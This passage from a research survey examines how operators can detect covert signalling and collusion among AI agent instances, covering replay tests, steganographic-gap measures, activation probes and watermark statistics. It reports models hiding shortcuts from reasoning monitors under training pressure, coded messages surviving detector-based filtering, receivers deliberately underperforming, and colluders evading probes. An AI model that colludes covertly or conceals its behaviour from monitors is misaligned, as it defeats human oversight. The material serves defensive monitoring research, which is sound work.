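A sender can also lower its rate by spreading one payload over many sessions. Current detectors largely miss this because, according to Ghanem, they start afresh with each session. Suppose a signal shifts the score of each session by 0.2 standard deviations. A test of single sessions with a 1% false-positive rate would flag only 1.7% of these sessions. Over 400 sessions, the average score would be four standard errors from the mean for sessions without a signal.

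Ghanem suggests storing a summary of each agent's behaviour and combining the summaries across sessions. This requires a stable identifier for each agent. If only 100 of the 400 sessions belonged to the signaller and the rest to innocent agents, the combined shift would be one standard deviation instead of four. Linking sessions correctly may therefore matter more than improving the test applied to each session.

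Ghanem also suggests keeping a running total of the evidence and raising an alarm when it crosses a threshold. Evidence of a weak signal can then build up, but the alarm may come long after the payload has arrived. Neither remedy helps much if the agents need to send only a few bits in total.

### Training against a detector

A sender can adapt without planning to. If a detector's verdict influences training, even by accident, training can favour behaviour that the detector misses. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a related effect involving shortcuts, which are ways to get a good score on a task without doing it properly. Google examined a training run in which the training process had access to a model's written reasoning and put direct pressure on it.

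The run was small and not part of any production model. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention grew from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the training process could not see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the model learned to mention them less because the training process could see its reasoning.

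If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 by the end, but the model mentioned only 80 of them, down from 89. Someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was taking fewer shortcuts.

OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* reports that putting light optimisation pressure on a model's reasoning, by including a monitor of that reasoning in the training reward, produced more capable and better-aligned agents.

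As with Google's model, training covert signallers against what a monitor can see may remove the visible evidence and leave the behaviour in place. But Google's model only had to stop mentioning something, whereas a covert signal has to remain readable to a receiver, so a penalty for detectable codes might eliminate them. For a code to survive, training must also reward an outcome that depends on the message getting through. Motwani and colleagues' argument has these two conditions, a penalty for detectable codes and a reward that depends on communication. When Mathew and colleagues created both in training, hidden communication sometimes persisted despite oversight and paraphrasing.

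An operator could create this pressure without adding a penalty, by removing flagged transcripts from its training data. Dimgba and Williams's detection rates show how quickly this could weaken a detector. Suppose half of the coded messages in the data use token rank and half use synonyms, and each new model reproduces whatever mixture remains after filtering. At the strict setting, the detector would catch 25% of coded messages at first. After five rounds of filtering and retraining, about 97% of the remaining coded messages would use synonyms. The detector would then catch less than 3% of coded messages, and the operator could mistake the drop in alarms for a drop in signalling.

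Real training wouldn't copy the mixture so exactly, but as a precaution an operator can keep at least one test entirely out of training, including data filtering and the choice between candidate models, and use it only to measure. If alarms fall on the detector used for filtering but not on the reserved test, the signalling has probably changed form. The reserved test would need to measure something different from the filtering detector, because a model that has learned to pass one test of word frequencies may also pass another.

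## Does it help to test the receiver instead of the text?

Even if a sender passes every test of word frequencies, its signal is useless unless it influences the receiver. In the "begin" and "start" scheme, no test of the text alone can find the code, but a monitor that can rerun the receiver can replace "begin" with "start" and check whether the receiver acts differently. A receiver with the secret list reads a different bit and may change its behavior, while an agent without the list has no reason to.

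### How much does a message help its reader?

Anwar and colleagues compare the suspected receiver with a Sentinel, a trusted agent of similar ability that doesn't know the code. The monitor chooses a task on which the hidden information would help, and both agents attempt it with and without the message. The message's value to an agent is the improvement in its average score U:

I = U(with the message) − U(without it)

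The steganographic gap is the receiver's improvement minus the Sentinel's:

Δ = I_receiver − I_Sentinel

Suppose an agent's newsletter secretly encodes whether a borrower will default, and the monitor asks the receiver and the Sentinel to predict the outcome. Without the newsletter, each is right 50% of the time. With it, the receiver is right 90% of the time and the Sentinel 60%, perhaps because a gloomy tone hints at a default. The receiver gains 40 percentage points and the Sentinel 10, so the gap is 30 points. Dividing the gap by the receiver's gain gives a normalised gap of 0.75, which means the Sentinel missed three quarters of the benefit.

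The gap depends on how useful the hidden information is for the task, not on how many bits it takes up. One bit that settles a loan decision can produce a large gap, and token-level tests are weakest against short, valuable messages like this. A page of hidden text produces no gap if it doesn't help with the task.

### Trials of the steganographic gap

Anwar and colleagues tested the gap in settings where the same model writes and reads the coded text. In one experiment, they trained three models to track a series of coin flips. One wrote normally. Another wrote "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails, and the last could also use "East" for heads and "West" for tails.

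| Receiver | Sentinel | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|
| Four codewords | No codewords | 0.92 |
| Two codewords | No codewords | 0.70 |
| Four codewords | Two codewords | 0.29 |

The gap was about zero when the same model played both parts. It also shrank when the researchers made an untrained Sentinel reason for longer about the two-codeword text, because the Sentinel then worked out the code more often.

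A larger experiment used summaries of loan applications. The correct decision depended on the applicant's nationality, which the summaries conveyed through one of six codes. The codes included the choice between upper-case and lower-case headings, between "employment" and "job", and between a favourable and an unfavourable reading of the same facts. The receiver was right every time, and its advantage over a Sentinel trained on ordinary summaries ranged from 27 to 52 percentage points. Two of the codes relied on the meaning of the text, so paraphrasing barely affected them, but the receiver's advantage revealed them too.

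The 52-point gap for the heading code was partly an artefact of the coded summaries' unfamiliar style, which lowered the Sentinel's accuracy. When the Sentinel rewrote each summary in its own style before deciding, its accuracy rose from 48% to 65%, which cuts the gap to about 35 points.

In a related test, a model had learned to summarize Welsh applicants in a more positive tone than English ones. The untrained model could predict the loan decision from those summaries just as well, with about 88% accuracy, so there was no positive gap. Anwar and colleagues don't count such a code as steganography, because any capable model can read it.

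If instances of one model share a convention because they have the same weights, a Sentinel with those weights can decode it too, and the gap will be close to zero. A Sentinel from another model family might reveal a gap. In an experiment where GPT-4.1 learned to reason in a cipher, GPT-5 Sentinels showed larger gaps than GPT-4.1 Sentinels did, possibly because the GPT-4.1 Sentinels could partly decode the cipher.

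### What can distort the gap

The loan experiment shows how a confused Sentinel can make ordinary text look coded. A receiver can cause the opposite error by deliberately doing badly on the monitor's task. Anwar and colleagues suggest hiding the Sentinel's identity or using several Sentinels, so that the receiver can't tell how badly it needs to perform. They also acknowledge that a positive gap doesn't show intent, since the Sentinel may be less capable. A receiver that legitimately knows more, for example because it has access to a customer's history, could also produce a gap.

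The choice of task is a greater difficulty. Rot13 replaces each letter with the one 13 places along and leaves digits alone. When the researchers applied it to solutions of maths problems, the gap was near zero if the task was to give the answer, because the Sentinel could still read the numbers. The gap rose sharply when the task was to find remarks showing that the model had detected that it was being tested. A monitor therefore needs tasks that cover the secrets it is meant to detect.

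The effect also has to appear during the test, so the test would miss a receiver that stores a secret and uses it next month. And the monitor must be able to replay the message safely, which is easy when the receiver only writes an answer and harder when it is an agent that moves money.

The gap is an estimate, so the monitor must allow for chance before raising an alarm. If both agents are right about 70% of the time and the monitor already knows each one's accuracy without the message, it needs roughly 900 messages to detect a gap of 5 percentage points half the time, at a 1% false-positive rate.

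### Rewording the message and replaying the receiver

Denamganaï avoids the choice of task by measuring what the receiver does in its own job. The method, Partner-Outsider Positive Listening (PoPLi), works on logged prompts:

1. The monitor finds a prompt in which the suspected partner received the speaker's message, and replays it several times.
2. Another model rewords the message but keeps its meaning, and the monitor replays the prompt with the new wording.
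3. The monitor calculates the total variation distance between the partner's actions before and after the change.
4. It repeats these steps with an outsider, which is a fresh copy of the partner's model with the same role and public history but without the partner's private instructions, memory and notes.
5. It subtracts the outsider's distance from the partner's.

Suppose the partner holds its price in all five replays of a message that begins with S, but lowers it in four of five replays when the message is reworded to begin with T. The partner's distance is 0.8. If the outsider raises its price in four of five replays of each version, its distance is zero.

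Two sets of five replies can differ by chance even if the message stays the same. The monitor therefore replays the original prompt again and subtracts the distance between the two sets of replies to it. If that distance is 0.2 for the partner and zero for the outsider, PoPLi is 0.6.

Denamganaï tried this in simulated markets with three sellers and three buyers, all running on DeepSeek v4-flash. One seller's remarks came from a script. Each row of the table uses 40 trading hours from ten markets, and the last two rows use the same ten markets. For comparison, Claude Haiku 5.5 read either the scripted seller's messages or everyone's and judged whether there was collusion in the market. The last two columns show how many of the ten markets it flagged.

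| Market | PoPLi (95% interval) | Speaker's messages | All sellers' messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| No collusion | −0.02 (−0.09 to 0.04) | 0 | 9 |
| Joint reward, neutral remarks | −0.01 (−0.13 to 0.10) | 0 | 10 |
| Joint reward, intention stated openly | −0.10 (−0.22 to 0.00) | 0 | 10 |
| First-letter code | 0.59 (0.41 to 0.75) | 0 | 6 |
| Code, stated intention agrees with it | 0.48 (0.32 to 0.64) | 0 | 9 |
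| Code, stated intention contradicts it | 0.53 (0.30 to 0.74) | 0 | 9 |

PoPLi was clearly positive wherever there was a code. The monitor that read only the speaker's messages answered "no" in all 50 markets. When it read every seller's messages, it flagged nine of the ten markets where nobody had instructions to collude, because the unscripted sellers talked openly about price floors. Some of those flags may be fair, since such talk is suspicious in itself, but the monitor never identified the pair that had the code.

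The outsider raised its price in 89% of its replies, which weakens the comparison because it had little room to react to anything. Denamganaï therefore also compared each reply with the listener's own usual price. On this measure, the gaps with a code were between 0.39 and 0.64, and those without one stayed near zero. When the speaker stated an intention openly, the outsider did respond, but only slightly.

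### Codes that PoPLi can miss

The sellers in these markets did not know about the test and did not adapt to it. A partner that suspected a replay could ignore the code and act normally. PoPLi also cannot detect codes carried by meaning, because the rewording leaves them intact.

When the instances are copies of one model, the outsider has the same weights as the partner. It would also respond to a code that comes from those weights, so the difference between their responses would shrink. Denamganaï suggests adding an outsider from another provider's model but has not tested this. If someone has fine-tuned only the partner, a copy of the original model could serve as the outsider.

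The other limit is that the partner's prompt spelled out the code, and the monitor had that prompt. The partner's own notes also mentioned the code in all 40 of the code market's replayed hours, so an operator could have found it by reading the log. The experiment is therefore good evidence that PoPLi measures the right thing, but it doesn't show how PoPLi performs when nobody can read the code in the log, which is when an operator would most need it.

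### Looking for dependence between agents

If the monitor can't replay the partner, it may still have a record of messages and actions. It can test whether the two are related by estimating their mutual information:

I(M; A) = Σ P(m, a) ln[P(m, a) / (P(m)P(a))]

Here m is a feature of the message, such as its first letter, and a is the partner's action. The formula gives the relative entropy between the observed joint distribution of m and a and the distribution expected if they were independent. If S and L are equally common, and the partner lowers its price after 80% of L's and 20% of S's, the mutual information is 0.19 nats.

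Denamganaï shows that this quantity, I, limits how much a listener responds to messages. On average, the total variation distance between its actions after a particular message and its usual actions is at most √(I/2). In this example, the distance is 0.30 and the limit is 0.31.

To find the chance level, the monitor can shuffle the partner's actions among the rounds and recalculate. With 100 rounds, independent messages and actions would give about 0.005 nats on average. The monitor then ranks the real record among the shuffled ones to get the p-value, as with the wrong keys in the test of agents' actions.

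This test has a serious weakness, because agents also react to the same events. When demand falls, every seller may mention lower prices and then lower its own, without using a covert code. Shuffling the rounds also breaks this innocent link between messages and prices, so honest sellers would fail the test.

Permuting identities can account for events that affect every seller. The monitor measures the dependence between every pair of sellers and checks whether the suspected pair stands out. Ten sellers form 45 pairs. If all ten are interchangeable, a pair named in advance has a 1 in 45 chance of showing the strongest dependence in any one session. If that pair ranked first in 3 of 20 independent sessions, the p-value would be about 0.009. If the monitor picked the pair after seeing the results, the same count would be weak evidence, since some pair would do that well by chance about a third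 of the time.

Interchangeability is a strong condition. Copies of one model with the same instructions and information may meet it, but the behaviour of two sellers that share a supplier would be correlated even without covert signalling. The monitor would have to compare them with other pairs that share a supplier.

A carefully designed code can also leave no statistical link between messages and actions. In the "begin" and "start" scheme, the secret bits are random, so each action follows each word equally often, and a log would show zero mutual information between words and actions. PoPLi could still detect the code, because the replay keeps the partner's list fixed and changes only the word. A monitor without replays would have to compare the partner's actions with the sender's actions or, if it had the sender's information, with the secret. Denamganaï cites work by Bonjour and colleagues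 (2022) that looks for collusion in the mutual information between players' actions.

### Probing the agents' internal activity

An operator that runs the agents can also measure their activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it reads and writes. Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, used a probe that finds the direction in those numbers that best separates colluding from honest agents. An agent's score is how far its activations z point along that direction d:

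s = z · d

The agents' scores must then be combined to judge the group as a whole. One rule takes the highest score. Another assumes that two of four agents collude, and subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest. For scores of 3.0, 2.6, 0.4 and 0, the result is 2.6. Rose and colleagues argue that no single rule is likely to be best, because the best choice depends on how many agents collude and how strongly the collusion shows.

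The researchers trained the probes on simulated four-agent committees from their benchmark, NARCBench. In the collusion runs, two members privately agreed to push the worse of two options. The researchers then tested the probes, without retraining them, on six unfamiliar settings, such as code review and stock promotion, and on a blackjack game in which one player signalled the card count through table talk.

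In blackjack, the best probe-based rule for each of four open models reached an AUC between 0.99 and 1.00. Claude Sonnet, given the transcripts and a few examples from the committee data, caught only 11 of the 20 colluding runs. A probe can therefore detect signalling that a reader of the text misses.

Detection was harder in the six unfamiliar settings. On Llama-3.1-70B, the best rule caught 38% of colluding runs at a 1% false-positive rate. The 1% is rough because there were only 36 honest runs, so a single false alarm would make the rate nearly 3%.

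Results were worse again when nobody had told the agents to collude. Rose and colleagues had two agents check each other's work, but a software bug prevented them from sending enough of the work to check properly. Some agents approved it anyway, and the researchers counted 229 of the 480 rounds as collusion. Three of the five rules did no better than chance, and the best had an AUC of 0.73. The agents mentioned the collusion in writing in only 2 of the 229 cases, so it is unclear whether they were coordinating or just careless.

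### What are the probes detecting?

In the NARCBench committees, every colluder had received an instruction to collude and no honest agent had, so a probe could score well by detecting the instruction. Mohsin and Rahman (2026) tested this in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* by adding agents that received the instruction and refused it. The original type of probe could not distinguish these refusers from colluders (AUC 0.46).

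A new probe, also trained on refusers, caught 86% of collusion attempts at a 1% false-positive rate. But when the researchers removed the instruction and private messages from the context and remeasured the activations, its AUC for separating colluders from refusers fell from 1.00 to 0.61. The researchers trained another probe on agents that had all received the same prompt and chosen freely whether to collude. It caught 45% of attempts, and its AUC with the instruction removed was 0.73, which suggests that the activations contain some trace of the decision itself.

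The timing of the test also matters. After the committee had voted, a rule that only looked for votes for the colluders' option detected successful collusion with an AUC of 0.99, but it detected nothing before the vote. NARCBench scored its committees after the vote.

A probe that detects an instruction to collude adds little for an operator that can already read its agents' prompts. It would be more useful if the instruction were hidden or the goal were in the weights. Mohsin and Rahman tested the second case by fine-tuning agents to collude without being instructed to. Their strongest probe separated these agents from honestly trained ones with an AUC of 0.995, but with its threshold unchanged it also flagged between 21% and 28% of groups without the collusive training. The probe trained on free choices raised no false alarms in this test but detected only 14% of the colluding groups.

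Those groups still argued for their goal in private messages that the monitor didn't see, so the result doesn't show that a probe can find a code the agents never discuss. The probes' recall at a fixed threshold also fell from 87% to 71% when all agents learned that a monitor was reading their activations, and to 55% when colluders also had instructions to evade it.

Sometimes testing the text works better. On another set of episodes, where agents colluded openly without being instructed to, the probe did no better than chance, while a simple classifier based on word counts had an AUC of 0.89.

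### What access does each test need?

| Test | Access needed | How to set the chance level | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steganographic gap | Receiver, similar Sentinel, task with known answers | Variation in the two agents' scores | Secrets unrelated to the task |
| PoPLi | Logged prompts and the partner's model | Replays of the unchanged message | Codes carried by meaning |
| Mutual information | Record of messages and actions | Shuffled rounds or identities | Messages coded with fresh secret bits |
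| Activation probes | Internal activity and labelled examples | Scores of honest groups | Unfamiliar kinds of collusion |

Like a watermark detector, each of these tests needs a threshold that fixes its false-positive rate. Without a key, the monitor has to estimate the chance level from replays, shuffles or honest runs. The false-positive rate is accurate only if this comparison data resembles data from the agents under test. Mohsin and Rahman moved a probe, with its threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate, between committee votes and code review, and the rate rose to 2.5% in one direction and 4.0% in the other. Recalibrating the threshold on honest logs from the new task would correct this and requires no examples of collusion.

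PoPLi needs much less access than a probe, since the monitor never looks inside the model, and it needs access only to the receiver. A buyer's company could replay its own agent's prompts with the seller's messages reworded to find out whether its agent responds to a code, without access to the seller's model, prompt or sampling seeds. The replays do take extra computation. They required 46 replies for each trading hour tested, including those used to check whether the messages affected the outsider at all.

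## How could false alarms be kept down across many instances?

An operator with thousands of instances has to test every message, and nearly all of them are innocent. Suppose the instances write a million messages a day and 100 of those carry a hidden signal. A test with a false-positive rate of 0.001 and a power of 0.5 would flag about 50 of the 100, along with about 1,000 innocent messages, so fewer than 5% of its alarms would be correct.

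A stricter cut-off reduces false alarms but misses more signals. If the test uses a z-score, lowering the false-positive rate to one in a million leaves about one false alarm a day, but the power falls to about 5%, so the monitor finds only 5 of the 100. To find 50 again, it needs about 2.4 times as much text for each decision, which it might get by pooling a sender's messages, as in pooled steganalysis.

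This arithmetic also takes the advertised false-positive rate at face value. The real rate can be much higher, partly because innocent instances write alike.

### Why copies of one model resemble each other

Copies of a model share its weights, so they tend to make the same choices. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) compared answers to open-ended prompts from 23 models in 13 languages. The average similarity was 0.857 between answers from the same model and 0.750 between answers from different models. Agents in one system usually also share a system prompt, a report template, a house style, and the documents they quote.

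Copies of a model write alike even when they aren't signalling, so a monitor that flagged pairs of instances for similarity would flag most of them. It needs a baseline for how similar innocent copies are. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) makes this objection to *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), which reported that 25 models' metaphors about time fell into just two main clusters. It argues that "a similarity threshold without a null distribution is not a measurement". Two agents should be compared with other copies that had the same prompt, template and documents.

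### Repeated phrases and unlucky keys

Shared phrases can also cause false alarms for a monitor that has a key. Suppose 1,000 instances open their reports with the same 12-token sentence, and the key happens to make 10 of those tokens green instead of the expected 6. About one key in 50 would make at least 10 of them green. If each report has 200 tokens, the pooled log contains about 4,000 extra green tokens, which gives a z-score of 18 even though no instance is signalling.

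Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues (2023), in *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models*, measured how much repetition can distort a watermark test. One unmarked 256-token text about a genus of insects had a p-value of 10⁻²¹ because it repeated the same few tokens. They then ran a million tests on Wikipedia passages, using 100,000 texts and ten keys, and the usual z-test produced far more false positives than it should have. The false-positive rate matched the theory almost perfectly once they used exact p-values and scored each combination of context and token only once.

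A monitor that pools messages has to apply this rule to the whole log rather than to each message separately. The opening sentence then adds 4 extra green tokens instead of 4,000.

Removing repeats within each text isn't enough if the monitor uses one key on many texts. *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (Dao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the usual guarantee on the false alarm rate is an average over all possible keys. If 90% of keys never flagged an innocent text and the other 10% flagged one in ten, the average would be 1%, but a monitor with one of the bad keys would raise ten times as many false alarms as expected.

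One study tested 1,000 random keys on large collections of unmarked text, using detectors with an advertised false-positive rate of 1%. For the green-list, Gumbel-max and TextSeal schemes, around 10% of keys flagged more than 1.5% of web pages or computer code. These keys happen to favour common word pairs. Schemes whose key depends on the last four tokens had fewer bad keys, except on repetitive text such as code.

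Dao and colleagues also tested a SynthID detector that sets its cut-off using a sample of innocent text. When the sample was web pages, the detector worked as intended on other web pages, but it flagged over a third of unmarked code texts for the average key.

Their remedy is to replace the p-value cut-off α with α²/4, which is 0.000025 for α = 0.01. If the average false-positive rate over keys is at most 0.000025, no more than 0.5% of keys can have a rate above 0.5%, because otherwise they alone would push the average higher. With this cut-off, none of the 1,000 keys had a false-positive rate above 1.5% on any collection. On long texts, the detection rate for Gumbel-max fell only slightly, from 98.6% to 95.3%. The drop was larger on short passages, which agents often write. The correction also requires a test that is already valid on average over keys, so it can't fix a detector whose cut-off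 comes only from sample texts.

### Patterns that come from somewhere else

Anthropic applies its watermark worldwide and puts nothing in it that identifies a user or a chat, so unrelated instances of the same model can share a hidden pattern that none of them chose. Comparing them with an unwatermarked clean copy could flag every instance, so the clean copy needs to use the same watermark.

Quotation can also cause false alarms, because if one agent sends a coded message and fifty others quote it, all fifty replies contain the code. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, ran into this problem when they prompted models with watermarked text, because a model may repeat what it has just read. They therefore skip any context that already appears in the prompt and any combination of context and token they have already scored. A monitor can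 do the same if it can see what each agent had read.

With access to a model's weights, Sander and colleagues could detect traces of training on watermarked text at p < 10⁻⁵, even when only 5% of the training text was watermarked. The traces were hardly detectable in ordinary output, but a monitor that pools millions of tokens from many instances might detect them. An operator that trained its agents on another company's watermarked text could then find that company's pattern in all of them.

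### Evidence that can be checked after every token

Ideally, a monitor of running agents raises an alarm as soon as it has enough evidence. But if it recalculates an ordinary z-score after every token, each check adds another chance of a false alarm. With a fixed cut-off and a long enough log, it will eventually flag an honest instance by chance alone.

With e-values, a monitor can check after every token and still limit its chance of ever raising a false alarm. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) defines an e-value as a score that is never negative and averages at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. It is like the payout from a fair one-dollar bet that the null hypothesis is false. If the monitor reinvests its winnings at every token, its money is the product of the e-values so far. This product is an example of an e-process. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches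 1/α under the null hypothesis is at most α. For α = 0.01, the monitor raises an alarm when the product reaches 100.

Luo, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Online LLM Watermark Detection via Rao-Blackwellized E-Processes*, build an e-value from Aaronson's score Z = −log(1 − U), where U is the token's keyed number:

E = (1 − λ)e^(λZ)

The constant λ, between 0 and 1, sets how aggressive the bet is. With λ = 0.5, a token with U = 0.40 multiplies the total by 0.65, one with U = 0.80 multiplies it by 1.12, and one with U = 0.99 multiplies it by 5. In unmarked text, the multiplier averages exactly 1.

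If every token in a marked text is an even choice between two words, the best λ is 1/3, and the logarithm of the product grows by about 0.094 nats per token. It reaches ln 100, or 4.6 nats, after about 50 tokens. Aaronson's sum needs about 30 tokens at the same false-positive rate, but only if the monitor checks once, at a length fixed in advance.

The best λ isn't known beforehand, so Luo and colleagues either estimate it from earlier tokens or average the products for several values. Su, Wang and Zhao (2026), in *Online LLM watermark detection via e-processes*, choose each bet from the scores seen so far. Both papers prove that these methods keep the false-positive rate at or below α whenever the monitor stops. They also prove that suitable versions of their tests eventually detect a Gumbel-max watermark, under assumptions such as no token being almost certain.

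In experiments on simulated data and small open models, both teams found that ordinary sums raised far too many false alarms when checked continuously, while the e-processes kept false alarms within their limit. Aaronson's sum often missed fewer marked texts than the e-processes did, as expected given its weaker guarantee. In some of Su and colleagues' settings, however, an e-process missed fewer than the best sum. Luo and colleagues also tried a rival method that compares the text with a reference model. It missed many marked texts when the reference model was smaller than the model that wrote them.

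### Testing fifty million pairs

Ten thousand instances form 49,995,000 pairs. Testing each pair at a false-positive rate of 0.01 would produce about 500,000 false alarms on average, even if no instances were signalling covertly.

A monitor can keep the chance of any false alarm at or below 0.01 by dividing 0.01 by the number of pairs of instances it tests. With 50 million pairs, each pair's e-process must reach 5 billion instead of 100 to raise an alarm, which is 22 nats of evidence instead of 4.6. At 0.094 nats per token, this takes about 240 tokens instead of 50. A faint code that yields 0.005 nats per message takes about 4,500 messages to detect instead of 920, and many pairs will never exchange that many.

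The evidence needed grows slowly with the number of tests. Ten times as many instances form a hundred times as many pairs, which raises the requirement by 4.6 nats. Testing every group of three among 10,000 instances would take about 30 nats. The monitor needs less evidence if it tests only pairs that communicate. If each instance exchanges messages with 20 others, there are 100,000 pairs to test, and 16 nats is enough.

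Dividing the error rate this way works even when the tests depend on each other, as they do here. Each instance belongs to 9,999 pairs, so one agent with an odd writing style can make thousands of pairs look suspicious.

A milder standard is to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged pairs that are innocent. This directly addresses the problem in the opening example, where 95% of alarms were wrong. Wang, Ma and Ma (2026), in *Query-Efficient Scan-and-Search Watermark Localization*, describe a rule called e-BH that does this for e-values. The monitor ranks all m pairs by their e-values and finds the largest number i for which the i-th highest e-value is at least

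m/(αi)

It then flags the top i pairs. This keeps the false discovery rate at or below α whatever the dependence between the pairs.

With 50 million pairs and α = 0.1, a single flagged pair would need 20 nats of evidence. If 1,000 pairs qualified together, each would need only 13 nats, and on average at most 10% of flagged pairs would not be signalling. How far the threshold falls therefore depends on how many pairs are signalling. If only one is, the threshold stays close to 20 nats. If none are, every flag is a false alarm.

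### Finding the marked passage

An alarm about a long log doesn't identify the passage that caused it, so an investigator has to find that passage next. Simply testing the highest-scoring passage can mislead, because any long text contains some passage that scores high by chance. Chen (2026) checked this in *Detecting Is Not Counting*, using text written by people. When a bound designed for a single passage was applied to the highest-scoring one, it overstated the number of watermark matches in 56% of documents in one set and 71% in another.

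*FissionGuard* (Wei, Bao and colleagues, 2026) controls the false discovery rate among the passages it reports as a text arrives. It uses random noise to split each token's p-value into two numbers that are independent in unmarked text. The monitor uses one number to find a passage and the other to test it, so its search can't bias the test. FissionGuard can also test whether more than a chosen share of the passage, such as 25%, carries the mark. For this test, it ignores as many of the strongest tokens as the null hypothesis allows to be marked.

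Chen's CountScan gives a minimum number of marked tokens for every passage at once. It adds up the evidence in a passage, then removes the strongest tokens one by one until the total falls below a threshold. The number removed is a lower bound on the number of matches. Covering every passage raises the threshold from ln(1/α) to ln(T/α), where T is the number of tokens scored. For 1,000 tokens and α = 0.05, the threshold rises from 3.0 to 9.9 nats. In Chen's experiments, the higher threshold lowered the bound by 11 to 13 tokens per passage.

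An investigator may want to combine several passages that bear on one decision. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Simultaneous Inference for Watermark Proportions in LLM-Generated Text*, developed a method called SACT that gives a lower bound on the watermarked share of any set of tokens, even if the investigator chooses the set after seeing the scores. They tried it on a 5,454-token report that mixed human text with watermarked passages. They scored each four-token context only once, so they left out 231 positions.

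All these bounds apply to the pattern and don't show where it came from. Chen notes that a token can match the key by coincidence or because someone copied it, and that nobody can use the key to tell these cases from text the model generated. Chen also proves that under some writing histories, a test can detect marked text reliably while no valid method can guarantee more than a fixed fraction of the matches. So a monitor may be sure that a log contains coded words but be unable to tell how many.

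### What can a flag justify?

None of these methods removes the need to know how innocent text behaves.

| Method | What it limits | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| E-process | Chance of ever raising a false alarm | Each unmarked token's score has a known distribution, whatever came before |
| e-BH | Expected share of flags that are false | Each innocent pair's e-value averages at most 1 |
| FissionGuard | Expected share of reported passages that are false | Keyed numbers at unmarked positions are independent of the text |
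| CountScan | Chance of overstating any passage's count | Nobody used the key to choose the unmarked words |
| SACT | Chance of overstating any selection's share | Scores at unmarked positions are independent, with a known distribution |

If the monitor has the signallers' key, the key's randomness largely ensures that these conditions hold once the monitor has removed repeats and quotations. Without the key, the monitor has to estimate how honest agents write, and e-values don't protect it from a wrong estimate. For example, the earlier monitor assumed a rate of 50% for "sunny" when the true rate was 53%. If it bets on a code that raises the rate to 55%, each "sunny" multiplies its total by 1.1 and any other word multiplies it by 0.9. The total for a typical honest agent then reaches 100 after about 4,600 messages.

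A flag therefore justifies further testing but doesn't establish collusion. In the opening example, the first test flags 1,050 messages, of which 1,000 are innocent and 50 are coded. If a second test has a false-positive rate of 1% and a power of 80%, it flags about 10 of the innocent messages and 40 of the coded ones, so 80% of the remaining alarms are correct. This works only if the two tests make independent errors, so the second should use different evidence, such as the receiver's response to a reworded message.

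Tests that need many replies per message become practical at this stage because only the flagged messages have to be checked. If each check took 46 replies, as in Denamganaï's simulated markets, checking the flagged messages would take about 48,000 replies, compared with 46 million for the whole day's messages. The operator could also rewrite flagged messages as a precaution, though this wouldn't affect messages the detector misses. Before calling any remaining case collusion, an investigator would still have to rule out quotation and watermarks, then find evidence of harmful or forbidden coordination.
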